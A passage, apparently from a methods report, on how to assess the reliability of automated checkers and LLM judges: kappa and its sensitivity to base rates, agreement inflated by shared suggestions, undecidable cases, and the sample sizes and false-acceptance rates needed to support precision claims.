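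Evaluators should report kappa between checkers together with the underlying counts. Suppose two checkers both accept 90 of 100 outputs, both reject two and disagree on eight, with each accepting four that the other rejects. They agree 92% of the time, but kappa is only 0.29, because two checkers who accept nearly everything would often agree by chance. If they had agreed to accept 46 outputs and reject 46 others, the same 92% agreement would give a kappa of 0.84. *DAFE* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2025) reports this problem on a set of trivia questions that the models nearly always answered correctly. LLM judges agreed with people on most answers, but some kappas were below 0.5.

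A high kappa does not prove accuracy either, because checkers who have all seen the same suggestion will agree more, whether or not it is right. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, highlighting GPT-4's labels on the screen in advance raised the share chosen by all five annotators from 8% to 38%.

The report should also include the number of undecidable cases, because checkers who must choose between "correct" and "wrong" will guess. For the medical notes, GPT-5 was instructed not to use "ambiguous" merely because it was uncertain, which may have turned some doubtful cases into positive verdicts.

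### What would settle whether a checker is reliable

The best test would use real outputs from the systems under evaluation, with verdicts that do not depend on the checker's opinion. In software security, running the program can supply such verdicts. For most text tasks, the nearest substitute is a panel of experts who have the full source and plenty of time, do not know where each output came from, and discuss the cases on which they disagree.

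The test has to be fairly large, because measuring a false acceptance rate of about 20% to within five percentage points takes roughly 250 wrong outputs. Shen had 111, and the study of AI reviewers had 94 dissimilar pairs. The results should also be broken down by type of output, since GPT-5's verdicts on the medical notes were mostly right when it had direct evidence and mostly wrong when it had only symptoms. A new model, judge or set of instructions requires a new test.

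If experts still disagree about a case after discussing it, no test can settle whether a checker judged it correctly. Evaluators can then measure only how closely the checker follows a particular group of people or set of guidelines.

How reliable a checker needs to be depends on the claim. In the example, checkers accepted 40 of 100 unmatched outputs. If they accept 40% of wrong outputs, they would be expected to accept 40 even if none of the 100 were correct. To show only that precision is above 0.50, an evaluator has to establish that the checkers accept fewer than 30% of wrong outputs, assuming that they accept 90% of correct ones and ignoring sampling error. Most of Jain and colleagues' judges would have failed that requirement by a wide margin.
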